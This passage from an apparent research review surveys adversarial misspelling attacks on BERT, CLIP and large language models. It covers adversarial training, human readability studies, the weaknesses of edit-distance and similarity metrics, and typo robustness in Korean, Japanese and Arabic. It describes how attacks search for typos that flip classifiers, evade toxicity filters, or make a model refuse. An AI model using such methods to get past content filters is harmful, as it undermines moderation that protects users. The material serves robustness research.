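
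The researchers trained BERT this way on film reviews, from five random starting points. For comparison, they also trained it with TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole tokens. The table gives percentages, averaged over the five runs for the two adversarially trained versions.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Success of one-edit Charmer attack | Success of word-replacement attack |
|---|---|---|---|
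| Ordinary | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
| With Charmer | 87.20 | 20.34 | 95.17 |
| With TextGrad | 80.94 | 67.34 | 71.36 |

Training with Charmer raised accuracy under a one-edit attack from about 33% to about 69%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 5.2 points. If accuracy is all that matters, this is worthwhile when attackers write more than about one review in eight. Training with Charmer gave no protection against an attack that replaces words with synonyms. Training with TextGrad helped against synonyms but appeared to make BERT slightly more vulnerable to misspellings, though this 3.3-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs and may be due to chance.

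The 20.34% success rate is not directly comparable with the 100% rates against the other two defences, because it was measured with one edit and they were measured with up to ten. In a rough comparison at one edit, the trained model did far better than the recogniser, which a single unrestricted edit could defeat on at least 71% of sentences. But the paper does not report how the trained model performs against ten edits. Unlike the encodings, the trained model also has no guarantee, and a better search might find errors that Charmer missed.

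Earlier attempts were much less successful. When Pruthi and colleagues retrained BERT on misspellings that had fooled it, accuracy under one edit barely rose, and accuracy under two edits fell from 24.6% to 20.2%. Adding random misspellings instead lowered both accuracies, to 41.0% and 15.8%. They observed that the models learned the training examples well but failed on attacks on new words. The 2024 method uses a different objective and search, and the two papers tested different edits, so it is unclear which of these differences explains its better results.

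Charmer is also slow to train with. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that, on a small version of CLIP, the standard Charmer attack took 118 seconds per batch of 128 texts. Their faster method, LEAF, which tries a fixed number of random positions and characters, took about 3 seconds. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on news topics under a one-edit attack was almost the same, at 60.2% when training with Charmer and 59.8% with LEAF.

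A larger CLIP model trained with LEAF on single edits also did better than the versions without LEAF training when the attacker could make up to five edits. The accuracy of those versions was close to zero from four edits onwards. On film-review sentences, however, one unrestricted edit still fooled the LEAF-trained model on about two-thirds of the sentences it had labeled correctly, compared with about 90% for the original model.

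## How readable are the altered texts, and how is readability measured?

People usually give an attacked text the same label as the original. Much less is known about whether they can recognise every misspelled word, and none of the studies of altered text described below timed its readers. A text can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a reader can tell that "The acting was dreadful, the plot was stupid and I was msirbalee" is a negative review without recognising the last word. A reader may also read "g0od" at full speed but suspect that the writer is trying to get past a filter.

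Papers often merge four measures:

| Measure | What the reader does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | Sorts the text into a category | Unreadable words that don't affect the category |
| Word recovery | Writes out the intended word | How much effort that took |
| Reading speed | Reads while researchers record the time | Words read quickly but wrongly |
| Noticing changes | Marks altered words, or says whether the text looks altered | Whether the text still makes sense |

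### Do people still give the same label?

Pruthi and colleagues ran a small human study under the heading "Human Intelligibility", but it measured only the sentiment label. In it, 48 of 50 attacked reviews and 49 of 50 unchanged ones kept their sentiment. They do not report how many people judged the reviews. With a sample of 50, the true share for attacked reviews could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%. Distinguishing a true rate of 96% from one of 98% would take more than a thousand reviews of each kind. The study therefore makes a large loss of meaning unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one.

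Li and colleagues ran a much larger study of TextBugger. They asked people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to label the sentiment or toxicity of 500 unaltered texts and 500 altered ones that had fooled a classifier, all drawn from film reviews and Wikipedia comments. Each person could label at most 20 texts, and 297 people gave 3,177 valid answers, about three per text. They gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. Almost all the wrong labels in both groups were for a few ambiguous texts.

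This is good evidence that TextBugger rarely changes the label people give to a text of ordinary length. The film reviews average 216 words, and in one test the attack changed about ten of them, so readers still had about 200 intact words. A short message would give them much less context. TextBugger also replaces some words with similar ones, and the study doesn't report separate results for misspellings.

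Changes to how words look can have a larger effect. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) altered the typography of toxic words in 108 ways and surveyed people about the results. Only 21 of the 108 consistently let people recognise the toxic content. This figure can't be applied to misspellings, and some of the alterations may have been extreme, but it shows the risk of assuming, without testing, that people can read an altered text.

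### Do people notice the changes?

Li and colleagues also asked participants to mark suspicious words or inappropriate expressions. Participants found 30.1% of the errors that the attack had added and 38.0% of those already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot, followed by substituted characters, and whole-word replacements were the hardest. Among the character substitutions, people mostly noticed "0" in place of "o" and seldom noticed "1" in place of "l".

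The researchers conclude that the changes are inconspicuous. That is fair for a single error but less so for a whole text. If a reader has a 30% chance of spotting each error, independently of the others, the chance of spotting at least one in a text with ten errors is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97 .$$

With two errors, the figure is 51%. A reader who notices an error may not suspect an attack, because people made mistakes in the original texts too. The instructions also make the result harder to interpret, since a participant might mark a misspelled insult because it is an insult.

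Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about film and service reviews for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They tested nine attacks that replace whole words, and measured how people labelled the texts separately from whether they suspected the texts had been altered. In the first part of the survey, each person saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time. The table gives percentages for unaltered texts, all nine attacks together, and two of the attacks.

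| Texts | Given the correct label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8 | 21.4 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 |
| Kuleshov attack | 86.8 | 63.9 |
| BAE attack | 55.4 | 50.6 |

People labeled texts from the Kuleshov attack almost as accurately as unaltered ones, but judged most of them to be computer-altered. People were less suspicious of BAE's texts, but BAE changed the apparent opinion far more often. Ranking the two attacks by labeling accuracy therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by suspicion.

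Dyrmishi and colleagues left out misspelling attacks because they consider them easy for people to detect, but the available figures don't clearly support this. When their participants judged a text to be altered, they identified 45% of the replaced words, whereas Li and colleagues' participants found only 30% of the added errors. The comparison is rough, because Dyrmishi and colleagues had told participants that a program had replaced words in some texts. Their review of earlier work also shows that the other misspelling attacks have had little testing, and it lists no human evaluation for DeepWordBug, the attack by Gao and colleagues.

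A misspelling can be obvious and still look like an accident. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MulTypo, a program that imitates typing mistakes. It replaces letters with ones from adjacent keys and swaps neighbouring letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos looked natural in 30 sentences, half altered by MulTypo and half by a program that made the same four kinds of edit without regard to the keyboard. In English, they judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others.

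A third of the MulTypo sentences looked unnatural, perhaps because some had as many as seven typos for every ten words. MulTypo puts more typos in the middle and at the end of words, where people make more mistakes. Its examples include "ideaa" for "ideas" and "greenm" for "green". Both change the last letter, which breaks the boundary-letter rule, so an attacker who follows that rule can't use some of the most realistic typos.

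### Can people make out the words?

The LEGIT dataset comes closest to measuring how readable altered texts are. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) created it in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* because attack designers had relied on intuitions, such as the idea that changing one or two characters doesn't affect legibility. Two of LEGIT's creators, Pruthi and Dhingra, had made that assumption in their own 2019 attack.

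The researchers took 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters and replaced some of the letters with similar-looking characters from over 100 scripts. They showed 150 people two altered versions of a word side by side, without the original. Participants chose the more legible version, or answered that both were equally legible or that neither was legible. After each round, the researchers made the two versions in each pair more alike, so participants had to make finer judgements. Three people judged each pair in the test set. At least two agreed on 92.7% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 49.1%.

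Seth and colleagues then trained TrOCR, a model that reads text from images, to give each altered word a legibility score $s$. A score above zero means that the word is legible. When people preferred one version to another, training reduced the penalty

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{other}}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty is small when the preferred version scores much higher.

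On words outside its training data, the model identified 90% of the legible versions, and 91% of those it classified as legible were legible. It picked the more legible of two versions 86% of the time, and 76% of the time when the two had similar shares of replaced letters.

An attack can also use the score as a filter, keeping only altered words that the model rates as legible. This filter doesn't necessarily make an attack weak. In a test on toxic comments, an attack that used it reduced a classifier's performance more than an earlier look-alike attack did when both replaced a small share of the letters.

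LEGIT has two important gaps. It covers only look-alike substitutions, not the insertions, deletions and swaps that most misspelling attacks use, and its participants never had to write down the word they saw. It therefore measures whether a word seems readable rather than whether people recover the right one. If someone turns "man" into "ban", a reader who doesn't know the original will find the result perfectly legible but read the wrong word. The researchers left out three-letter words for this reason. On the other hand, a sentence would often help readers work out words that they can't identify in isolation.

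Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, took 45 prompts from six tests of language models and used MulTypo to make three versions of each, with mild, moderate and severe typos. Two members of the research team judged, yes or no, whether each version kept its meaning and the information needed for the task. They also rated readability and realism on three-point scales, with the middle readability score meaning "understandable with effort". A third member settled disagreements.

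Separating meaning from key information is useful because a prompt can keep its general sense but lose a name that the answer depends on. However, the raters compared each version with the clean prompt. A misspelling looks easier to read when the correct word is visible, so their ratings are likely more favourable than those of someone who sees only the typos. LEGIT avoided this by hiding the original.

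### Where edit distance misleads

Human studies are slow and expensive, so most attacks rely on automatic measures. One of these, edit distance, ignores where in a word the changes are. "Kroblem", which changes the first letter of "problem", and "prohlem", which changes a middle one, are both one edit from the original. "Rpoblem" and "probelm" are also equally distant from it, although swapping the first two letters of a word slowed readers much more than swapping two inner letters in the eye-tracking experiments.

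Edit distance can rank misspellings in the wrong order of readability. The Levenshtein distance from "problem" is two for "probelm" and one for "prohlem", but the reading experiments suggest that words with swapped inner letters are easier to read than words with replaced letters.

Seth and colleagues tested a similar measure, using the number of replaced letters and the distance from the original word to predict whether an altered word was legible. The predictions agreed with the researchers' own judgements only 56.7% of the time.

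The total edit distance for a whole text also doesn't show how the edits are spread out. Li and colleagues report that, for two of their classifiers, nearly 80% of attacked film reviews were within 25 edits of the original. Twenty-five edits could put a small typo in each of 25 words, or make the four words that express the reviewer's opinion unrecognisable.

They also used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

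$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

This measure treats a misspelled word as a new word. "The movie was miserable" and "the movie was miserble" share three of their five distinct words, so they score 0.6. Changing "miserable" to "wonderful" also gives 0.6, although it reverses the opinion.

### Where sentence similarity misleads

Many attacks instead compare the vectors $p$ and $q$ that another model, a sentence encoder, gives the two texts. The score depends on the angle between them:

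$$S(p,q) = \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert q \rVert} .$$

TextBugger accepts an altered text only if its similarity score is at least 0.8. Li and colleagues found that the attack changed more words in longer texts without lowering the score. They explain that the share of altered words stayed small. However, a small share of the words can express most of a text's opinion.

A simplified encoder shows how text length affects the similarity score. Suppose the encoder sums one vector per word, with all word vectors orthogonal and equal in length. Replacing $m$ of $n$ words then gives a similarity of $1 - m/n$. In a four-word sentence, a single replacement gives 0.75, which fails the 0.8 threshold even if the new "word" is a harmless typo. In a 216-word review, an attacker could replace 43 words and still pass. Real encoders account for context and word order, but a fixed threshold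 can still be too strict for short texts and too lenient for long ones.

Like the classifier under attack, the encoder may misread "miserble" and give a low score to a sentence that people understand easily. Human ratings of word-replacement attacks show that encoders can also give high scores to changes that people reject.

### Tightening the rules until people agree

Morris and colleagues grouped the constraints on an attack into four kinds: preserving meaning, staying grammatical, overlapping with the original's characters, and not arousing suspicion. In their classification, misspelling attacks are meant to meet all but the grammar constraint, and they preserve meaning as long as readers can correct the misspellings. None of the constraints covers reading speed.

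They applied it to two attacks that replace words with synonyms. People saw the original and altered texts and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers didn't ask whether the texts were "similar", because people may call two sentences similar if they differ by only a few words. They set 4 ("agree") as the minimum acceptable average. One attack, TextFooler, averaged 3.28 although it already used a sentence encoder, and the other averaged 2.70.

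The researchers then used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9 and set the minimum for whole sentences at 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows the results against BERT before and after these changes.

| Texts | Meaning rating | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
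| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Implication (SNLI) | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| Implication (MNLI) | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Computer-altered film-review sentences also became harder to tell from real ones. People's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where random guessing would give 50%.

The checker found no grammatical errors introduced by the tightened attack, but people might still find some. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while the same checker found errors in only 17.7%.

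The large fall in success doesn't show how stricter rules would affect misspelling attacks. Morris and colleagues removed each new limit in turn. On film-review sentences, success rose from 10.6% to 52.9% without the word-similarity limit, to 28.7% without the sentence limit, and to 11.6% without the grammar checker. The word-similarity limit, which had the largest effect, uses vectors to compare the meanings of two known words, so it can't be applied to "miserble", which has no vector. The sentence threshold is also hard to reuse, because a score of 0.98 from one encoder may not mean the same as 0.98 from another.

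To apply this approach to misspellings, researchers would have to ask readers which misspellings they can understand and set the limits accordingly. LEGIT does this for look-alike characters, but none of the studies described here does it for ordinary typos.

### Readability with and without the boundary-letter rule

None of these human studies compares the readability of attacked texts that follow the boundary-letter rule with that of texts that break it. All the attacked reviews in the study by Pruthi and colleagues followed the rule. TextBugger applies it to deletions and swaps but not to substitutions, and its study doesn't compare the two groups. LEGIT replaces randomly chosen letters, so its data include words with altered outer letters, but its main results don't separate them from the rest.

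The Zéroe benchmark contains a suitable pair of attacks, the inner scramble and the full scramble, which differ mainly in the boundary-letter rule, but Eger and Benz tested both only on RoBERTa. At the highest level of damage, the full scramble was the third most harmful attack on all three tasks, while the inner scramble ranked between fifth and seventh.

Zéroe did not test its full scramble or its inner scramble on people. It considers the full scramble unrealistic because people could not read it either, and relies on the 2006 eye-tracking experiment as evidence that people can read inner scrambles. That experiment swapped only one pair of neighbouring letters in each altered word, whereas Zéroe can reorder all the inner letters.

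The evidence that the rule makes text easier to read still comes from laboratory experiments with swapped letters. To test the rule on attacked texts, researchers could run the same attack with and without it, time people as they read the results, and ask them to write out each altered word without seeing the original.

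## How do large language models handle misspelled words, in English and in other scripts?

Large language models can work out many randomly misspelled words, but typos chosen by an attacker lower their accuracy much more than random ones do. The models' skill at reading scrambled text therefore doesn't make the rules obsolete. The rules also exist to keep texts readable for people, and a model's ability to decode "pelborm" doesn't show that a person can. A more serious problem is that researchers wrote the rules for English. Some of them can be interpreted in two ways in Korean and Japanese, and one forbids an edit in Arabic that readers often don't notice.

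### How a model rebuilds a scrambled word

Some evidence supports the view that models are no longer vulnerable to these attacks. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which GPT-4 accurately restored heavily scrambled words. They then studied the internals of three smaller Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, to see how such repairs happen.

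Wang and colleagues picked words of at least ten letters that the models' tokenizer keeps whole when they are spelled correctly. They kept each word's first and last letters in place and shuffled a run of a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the inner letters. Shuffling half turned "relationship" into "relatinioshp". The tokenizer usually splits a scrambled word into several pieces, which the model then combines over a series of layers, each computing a new vector for every token. After each layer, Wang and colleagues compared the vector for the scrambled word's last piece with the vector for the correctly spelled word. Their score, SemRecScore, is the same angle-based similarity that attack designers use to compare sentences, and its maximum is 1.

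The two vectors had nothing in common at the start, and the score rose as the text passed through the layers. It ended close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were shuffled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the largest model, the score for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers, perhaps because the model had begun to treat them as unrelated words.

The researchers also replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores, which made almost no difference, even for fully scrambled words. They conclude that the models rely on the form of the word, whereas people turn to context when the form is not enough.

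That conclusion may be too strong. Llama models process text from left to right, so the vector for a scrambled word can include context only from the words before it, and the score doesn't measure how much later words would help. Few long words are anagrams of other words, so context matters less for them than for short pairs such as "form" and "from", which the experiment left out.

The score's link to the model's behaviour is also less certain than it looks. Wang and colleagues checked that a lower score went with a larger change in the text the model predicted next. The agreement was almost complete when they compared unscrambled words with full scrambles. But that comparison was almost certain to show agreement, because an unscrambled word matches itself perfectly.

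### Training a model on scrambled text

In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on English Wikipedia, two of them on text that hid the order of each word's inner letters. The first model learned from normal text. For the second, they alphabetized the inner letters of every word of four or more letters, which turns "because" into "bacesue". For the third, they alphabetized all the letters, which gives "abceesu". They then tested the models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

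| Training text | Training steps | Average score | Grammar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500,000 | 0.712 | 0.195 |
| Inner letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.675 | 0.106 |
| Inner letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.709 | 0.138 |
| All letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| All letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.694 | 0.083 |

With four times as much training, the model with sorted inner letters nearly caught up with the normal one, while the model with fully sorted words did not improve. Sperduti and Moreo infer that sorting the inner letters hides information that a model can recover, and that sorting the outer letters as well destroys some of it. But they did not give the normal model the extra training, which might have kept it ahead. Lost information also doesn't explain why the fully sorted model did better than the one with sorted inner letters after 500,000 steps.

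These models don't recognise scrambled words the way people do. The second model's vocabulary contains "bacesue" as a single token, so that model treats it as an ordinary spelling of "because". Sorting the letters in each input word first would still protect such a model against every scramble of a word's inner letters, as it does for robust encodings that group words by their sorted letters.

### Random typos and chosen typos

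Accuracy on random typos is an average over many altered texts, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst of them. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, measured how far apart chosen and random typos are. Their attack can replace a letter with one from an adjacent key, double a letter, leave one out or add a space. It uses the model's gradients to find the most influential words in a question $Q$, and tries a batch of random typos in them. It keeps the altered question $Q'$ with the lowest value of

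$$\mathcal{L}(T \mid Q') = -\log p(T \mid Q'),$$

where $T$ is the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The attack therefore looks for the typo that makes this refusal most likely, and repeats the search for each further edit.

The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that they worked through step by step. Running the attack on the larger models was too costly or impossible, so the researchers tested them on questions with typos chosen by attacking a smaller model.

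| Model | Typos chosen against | No typos | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Itself | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7B | Itself | 39.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Smaller model | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Smaller model | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | Smaller model | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

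Random typos did far less damage than chosen ones. They lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 39.2%, while four chosen typos lowered it to 27.1%. Gemma-7B did slightly better with random typos than with none (40.3% against 39.9%), but four chosen typos lowered its accuracy by ten points. Gemma-7B would have seemed robust if it had been tested only with random typos.

Gan and colleagues take GPT-4's small losses as a sign that typos hardly matter once a model understands text as well as people do. The test is too weak to establish this, because nobody searched for the typos that would most reduce GPT-4's performance, and typos chosen against one model are usually less effective against another. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also come from samples of only 100 questions.

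The attack does not always follow the usual five Pruthi-Jones constraints. Among the printed examples, "szfe" for "safe" satisfies all five, but "beec" for "beef" changes the last letter, "object ve" for "objective" puts a space inside a word, and "Tie-bound" for "Time-bound" replaces "Time" with another real word. Extra spaces were the most common edit, and the constraints forbid them, so these results do not show how much damage an attack that followed the constraints would do to the same models.

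Classification was easier to attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Llama 2 and Vicuna, two language models from 2023, as classifiers by placing each text between written instructions. They report that Charmer succeeded more than 95% of the time against these models. Charmer does not apply the five constraints by default, and both models are now several generations old.

*How Perturbations Propagate*, a 2026 study, compared chosen and random changes under closer control, although it changed tokens instead of letters. It used gradients to pick replacement tokens, then put random tokens in the same positions. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more in all six models, which were versions of GPT-2 and small versions of Qwen2.5. Because the position and number of changes were the same, the extra damage came from which tokens the search picked.

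### Broken tokens and changed letters

A misspelling changes a word's letters and usually also how the tokenizer splits it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* isolates the second effect by leaving the text unchanged and splitting it in an unusual way. For example, the model might receive "probable" as "prob" and "able" instead of as one token.

The researchers used published copies of OLMo-2-7B from many stages of its training to measure how far an unusual split moved the model's internal vector for the end of a prompt. The shift shrank during training in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. The model therefore learned to treat different splits of a text as similar, although it is normally trained on only one split of any text.

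The tolerance was incomplete, since different splits of the same programming problem could lead to different programs, some correct and some not. Later training to follow instructions brought large gains with both normal and unusual splits. Models that did better with normal splits generally did better with unusual ones too.

This may be one reason stronger models cope better with typos. However, it helps only with the damage caused by broken tokens. If an attacker changes "bear" to "beer", the tokenizer may keep both words whole, so the model receives an ordinary token with the wrong meaning.

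### Korean: what counts as a letter?

Korean writing combines letters, called jamo, into square blocks that each represent a syllable. The block 감 (*gam*) contains the letters ㄱ (*g*), ㅏ (*a*) and ㅁ (*m*). People type the letters one at a time, so a typing error can happen inside a block. "The first and last letter" could therefore mean the first and last blocks or the first and last jamo.

The difference is large even for a short word. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) use a sentence that begins with 감기가 (*gamgiga*), the word for a cold (the illness) with a grammatical ending. The word has three blocks and seven jamo. One of their typos drops the ㅁ, which leaves 가기가 (*gagiga*). The table applies the English rules to this typo under both readings.

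| Rule | If a letter is a block | If a letter is a jamo |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first letter | Broken: 감 becomes 가 | Kept: both begin with ㄱ |
| Keep the last letter | Kept | Kept |
| Spare words under four letters | Broken: the word has three | Kept: the word has seven |
| Leave the length unchanged | Kept: three blocks remain | Broken: seven jamo become six |

The typo also produces a real Korean word, since 가기 can mean "going". Both readings of the last-letter rule protect the grammatical ending 가 instead of the end of the noun, so the rule may help readability less than it does in English.

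Lee and Lee tested how such errors affect language models on KMMLU, a collection of 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams. They added five kinds of typo to the questions at random, affecting 5% to 25% of the syllables, or of the spaces when the typo was a deleted space. They left the answer choices unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five error rates. Guessing would score 25%.

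| Model | No typos | Adjacent key | Final consonant dropped | Jamo repeated | Space deleted | Jamo swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-2.4B | 41.9 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| EXAONE-7.8B | 47.2 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 41.4 |
| A.X-Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 46.4 |

EXAONE-7.8B lost 10 points at the highest level of damage. Swaps did the most harm to both EXAONE models, although in English, words with swapped inner letters are among the easiest misspellings to read. A swap in Korean can break up a block and leave loose jamo, which a tokenizer designed for whole blocks handles badly.

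Deleting spaces had little effect. This also differs from the English results, in which an inserted space defeated both word recognisers and robust encodings, though splitting a word in two is a different edit from deleting the space between two words. Spacing errors were the least harmful kind but also the most common, making up about half of a collection of 729,755 real Korean input errors.

Lee and Lee conclude that larger models are not more robust, noting that swaps lowered EXAONE-7.8B's accuracy by 5.8 points and the 2.4B version's by 3.5. Part of that difference arises because the larger model started with higher accuracy. As a share of each model's accuracy above chance, the losses were 26% and 21%. Two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, also lost more accuracy to errors inside syllables than to missing spaces. The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable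 than any of these.

### Can a Korean model repair its own input?

Correcting the text first did not help reliably. Lee and Lee used KoGEC, a program that corrects Korean grammar and spelling. It repaired some questions with loose jamo, but often missed typos that produced valid syllables. It also rewrote one badly damaged question about "accounting information" as a question about "information". After correction, accuracy on questions with adjacent-key typos fell slightly for all four models. Warning the models about possible typos had little effect on the exam questions, but on a Korean mathematics test it cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean questions from 34% to 18%.

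Asking the models to reason step by step worked better. It raised A.X-Light's accuracy from 46.2% to 52.1% on questions with swapped jamo, and from 49.5% to 57.1% on clean questions. The gap therefore grew from 3.3 to 5.0 points, and it also grew for two of the other three models. Reasoning made the models better at answering questions in general, but typos still lowered their accuracy.

Lee and Lee trained a simple classifier that could detect from a model's internal vectors whether a question contained typos. They tested it on new questions with a kind of typo that was absent from its training data. Given one clean and one damaged question, it ranked the damaged one as more likely to contain typos 91% to 94% of the time on average, depending on the model. Typos shifted the vectors in a distinctive direction even when the model answered correctly, so the classifier was not just detecting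 hard questions.

The researchers used this signal to decide when a model should reason step by step. Compared with reasoning about every question, this shortened replies by about 37% on average and kept much of the gain on questions with errors inside syllables. An attacker who knew about the classifier could look for typos that it misses, but the study tested only random typos.

### Japanese: one wrong key can replace a whole word

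People often type Japanese in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, show how one wrong key can change all the resulting characters. For example, "noseru" becomes 乗せる ("place on"), but the typo "nosetu" becomes の節, which contains the word for "phrase".

This error satisfies all five Pruthi-Jones constraints as typed. The typist has replaced one inner letter of a six-letter word and kept the first and last letters, "n" and "u". But the two versions have no characters in common on the page, and the edit distance between them is 3. The unchanged first and last keystrokes don't help readers, who can't see them.

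A Japanese typist who enters "sanka" can get 参加 ("participation") or 酸化 ("oxidation"), depending on which conversion they accept. The two words differ in both characters but are typed with the same letters, so rules based on keystrokes would not count replacing one with the other as an edit.

Mibayashi and Ohshima tested eleven models with up to about 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. They altered about 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question.

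| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keys swapped | 56.2% |
| One key replaced | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide letters and digits instead of narrow ones | 61.0% |

The two kinds of keyboard error caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The drop was especially large on commonsense questions, where average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 73.8% with swapped keys and 73.0% with replaced ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, fell from 70.8% to 61.5% across all the questions with keyboard errors, so reasoning did not prevent the loss.

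The other three errors seem almost harmless, but the test may understate their effect. The researchers drew the same-sound replacements from a prepared list, and the last two errors affect only Roman letters or digits, so questions without suitable words or characters would change little. Even when a word does change, the rest of the question can be enough for a model to answer. In a question about the controller of a Nintendo console, for example, "currently" became "original sin", which sounds the same in Japanese.

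The keyboard errors also differ somewhat from ordinary typing mistakes. The program could swap two letters that were not next to each other in the word, and it replaced vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants regardless of the keyboard layout.

### Arabic: an extra last letter that readers miss

Arabic has an alphabet, so the first and last letters of a word are easy to identify, but they may not matter to readers in the same way as in English. Laatyaoui and Saber (2026), in *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, designed an attack around two common spelling mistakes. One is confusing letters with similar sounds, such as س and ص, which are two kinds of "s". The other is adding the letter alif (ا) to the end of a word, which can look natural because Arabic spelling sometimes includes a silent alif.

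The attack ranks words with DeepWordBug's scoring method and makes one edit to each of the highest-ranked words. If a word contains one of six letters that have a similar-sounding counterpart, the attack replaces the letter with its counterpart. Otherwise, it adds an alif. On a BERT model that labels book reviews as positive or negative, one edit lowered accuracy from 74.08% to 71.84%, two edits lowered it to 70.86%, and five lowered it to 69.23%.

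In Laatyaoui and Saber's Arabic tests, one edit succeeded on about 3% of the reviews that the model had labeled correctly. The best single edit in Pruthi and colleagues' English tests succeeded on 49%. This difference does not mean that Arabic is harder to attack, because Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit, whereas Laatyaoui and Saber made one set change to a word without checking whether another would work better. Laatyaoui and Saber also used a version of BERT originally trained on English. Only 31% of the altered reviews that fooled it also fooled AraBERT, a model trained on Arabic.

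The study's human test is more directly relevant to the rules. Twenty native speakers looked at altered reviews for 15 seconds each. They noticed the changes in 44% of the reviews from this attack and 52% of those from an earlier attack that replaces letters with similar-looking ones. With 50 reviews per attack, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The difference between the two kinds of edit was larger. Readers missed 69% of the added letters but only 33% of the replacements. These percentages imply about 32 additions and 18 replacements, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, the boundary-letter rule forbids the edit that readers missed more often, because it changes the end of the word, and allows the more noticeable replacement inside the word. The test measured whether people noticed a change, not how quickly they read the text or whether they understood it.
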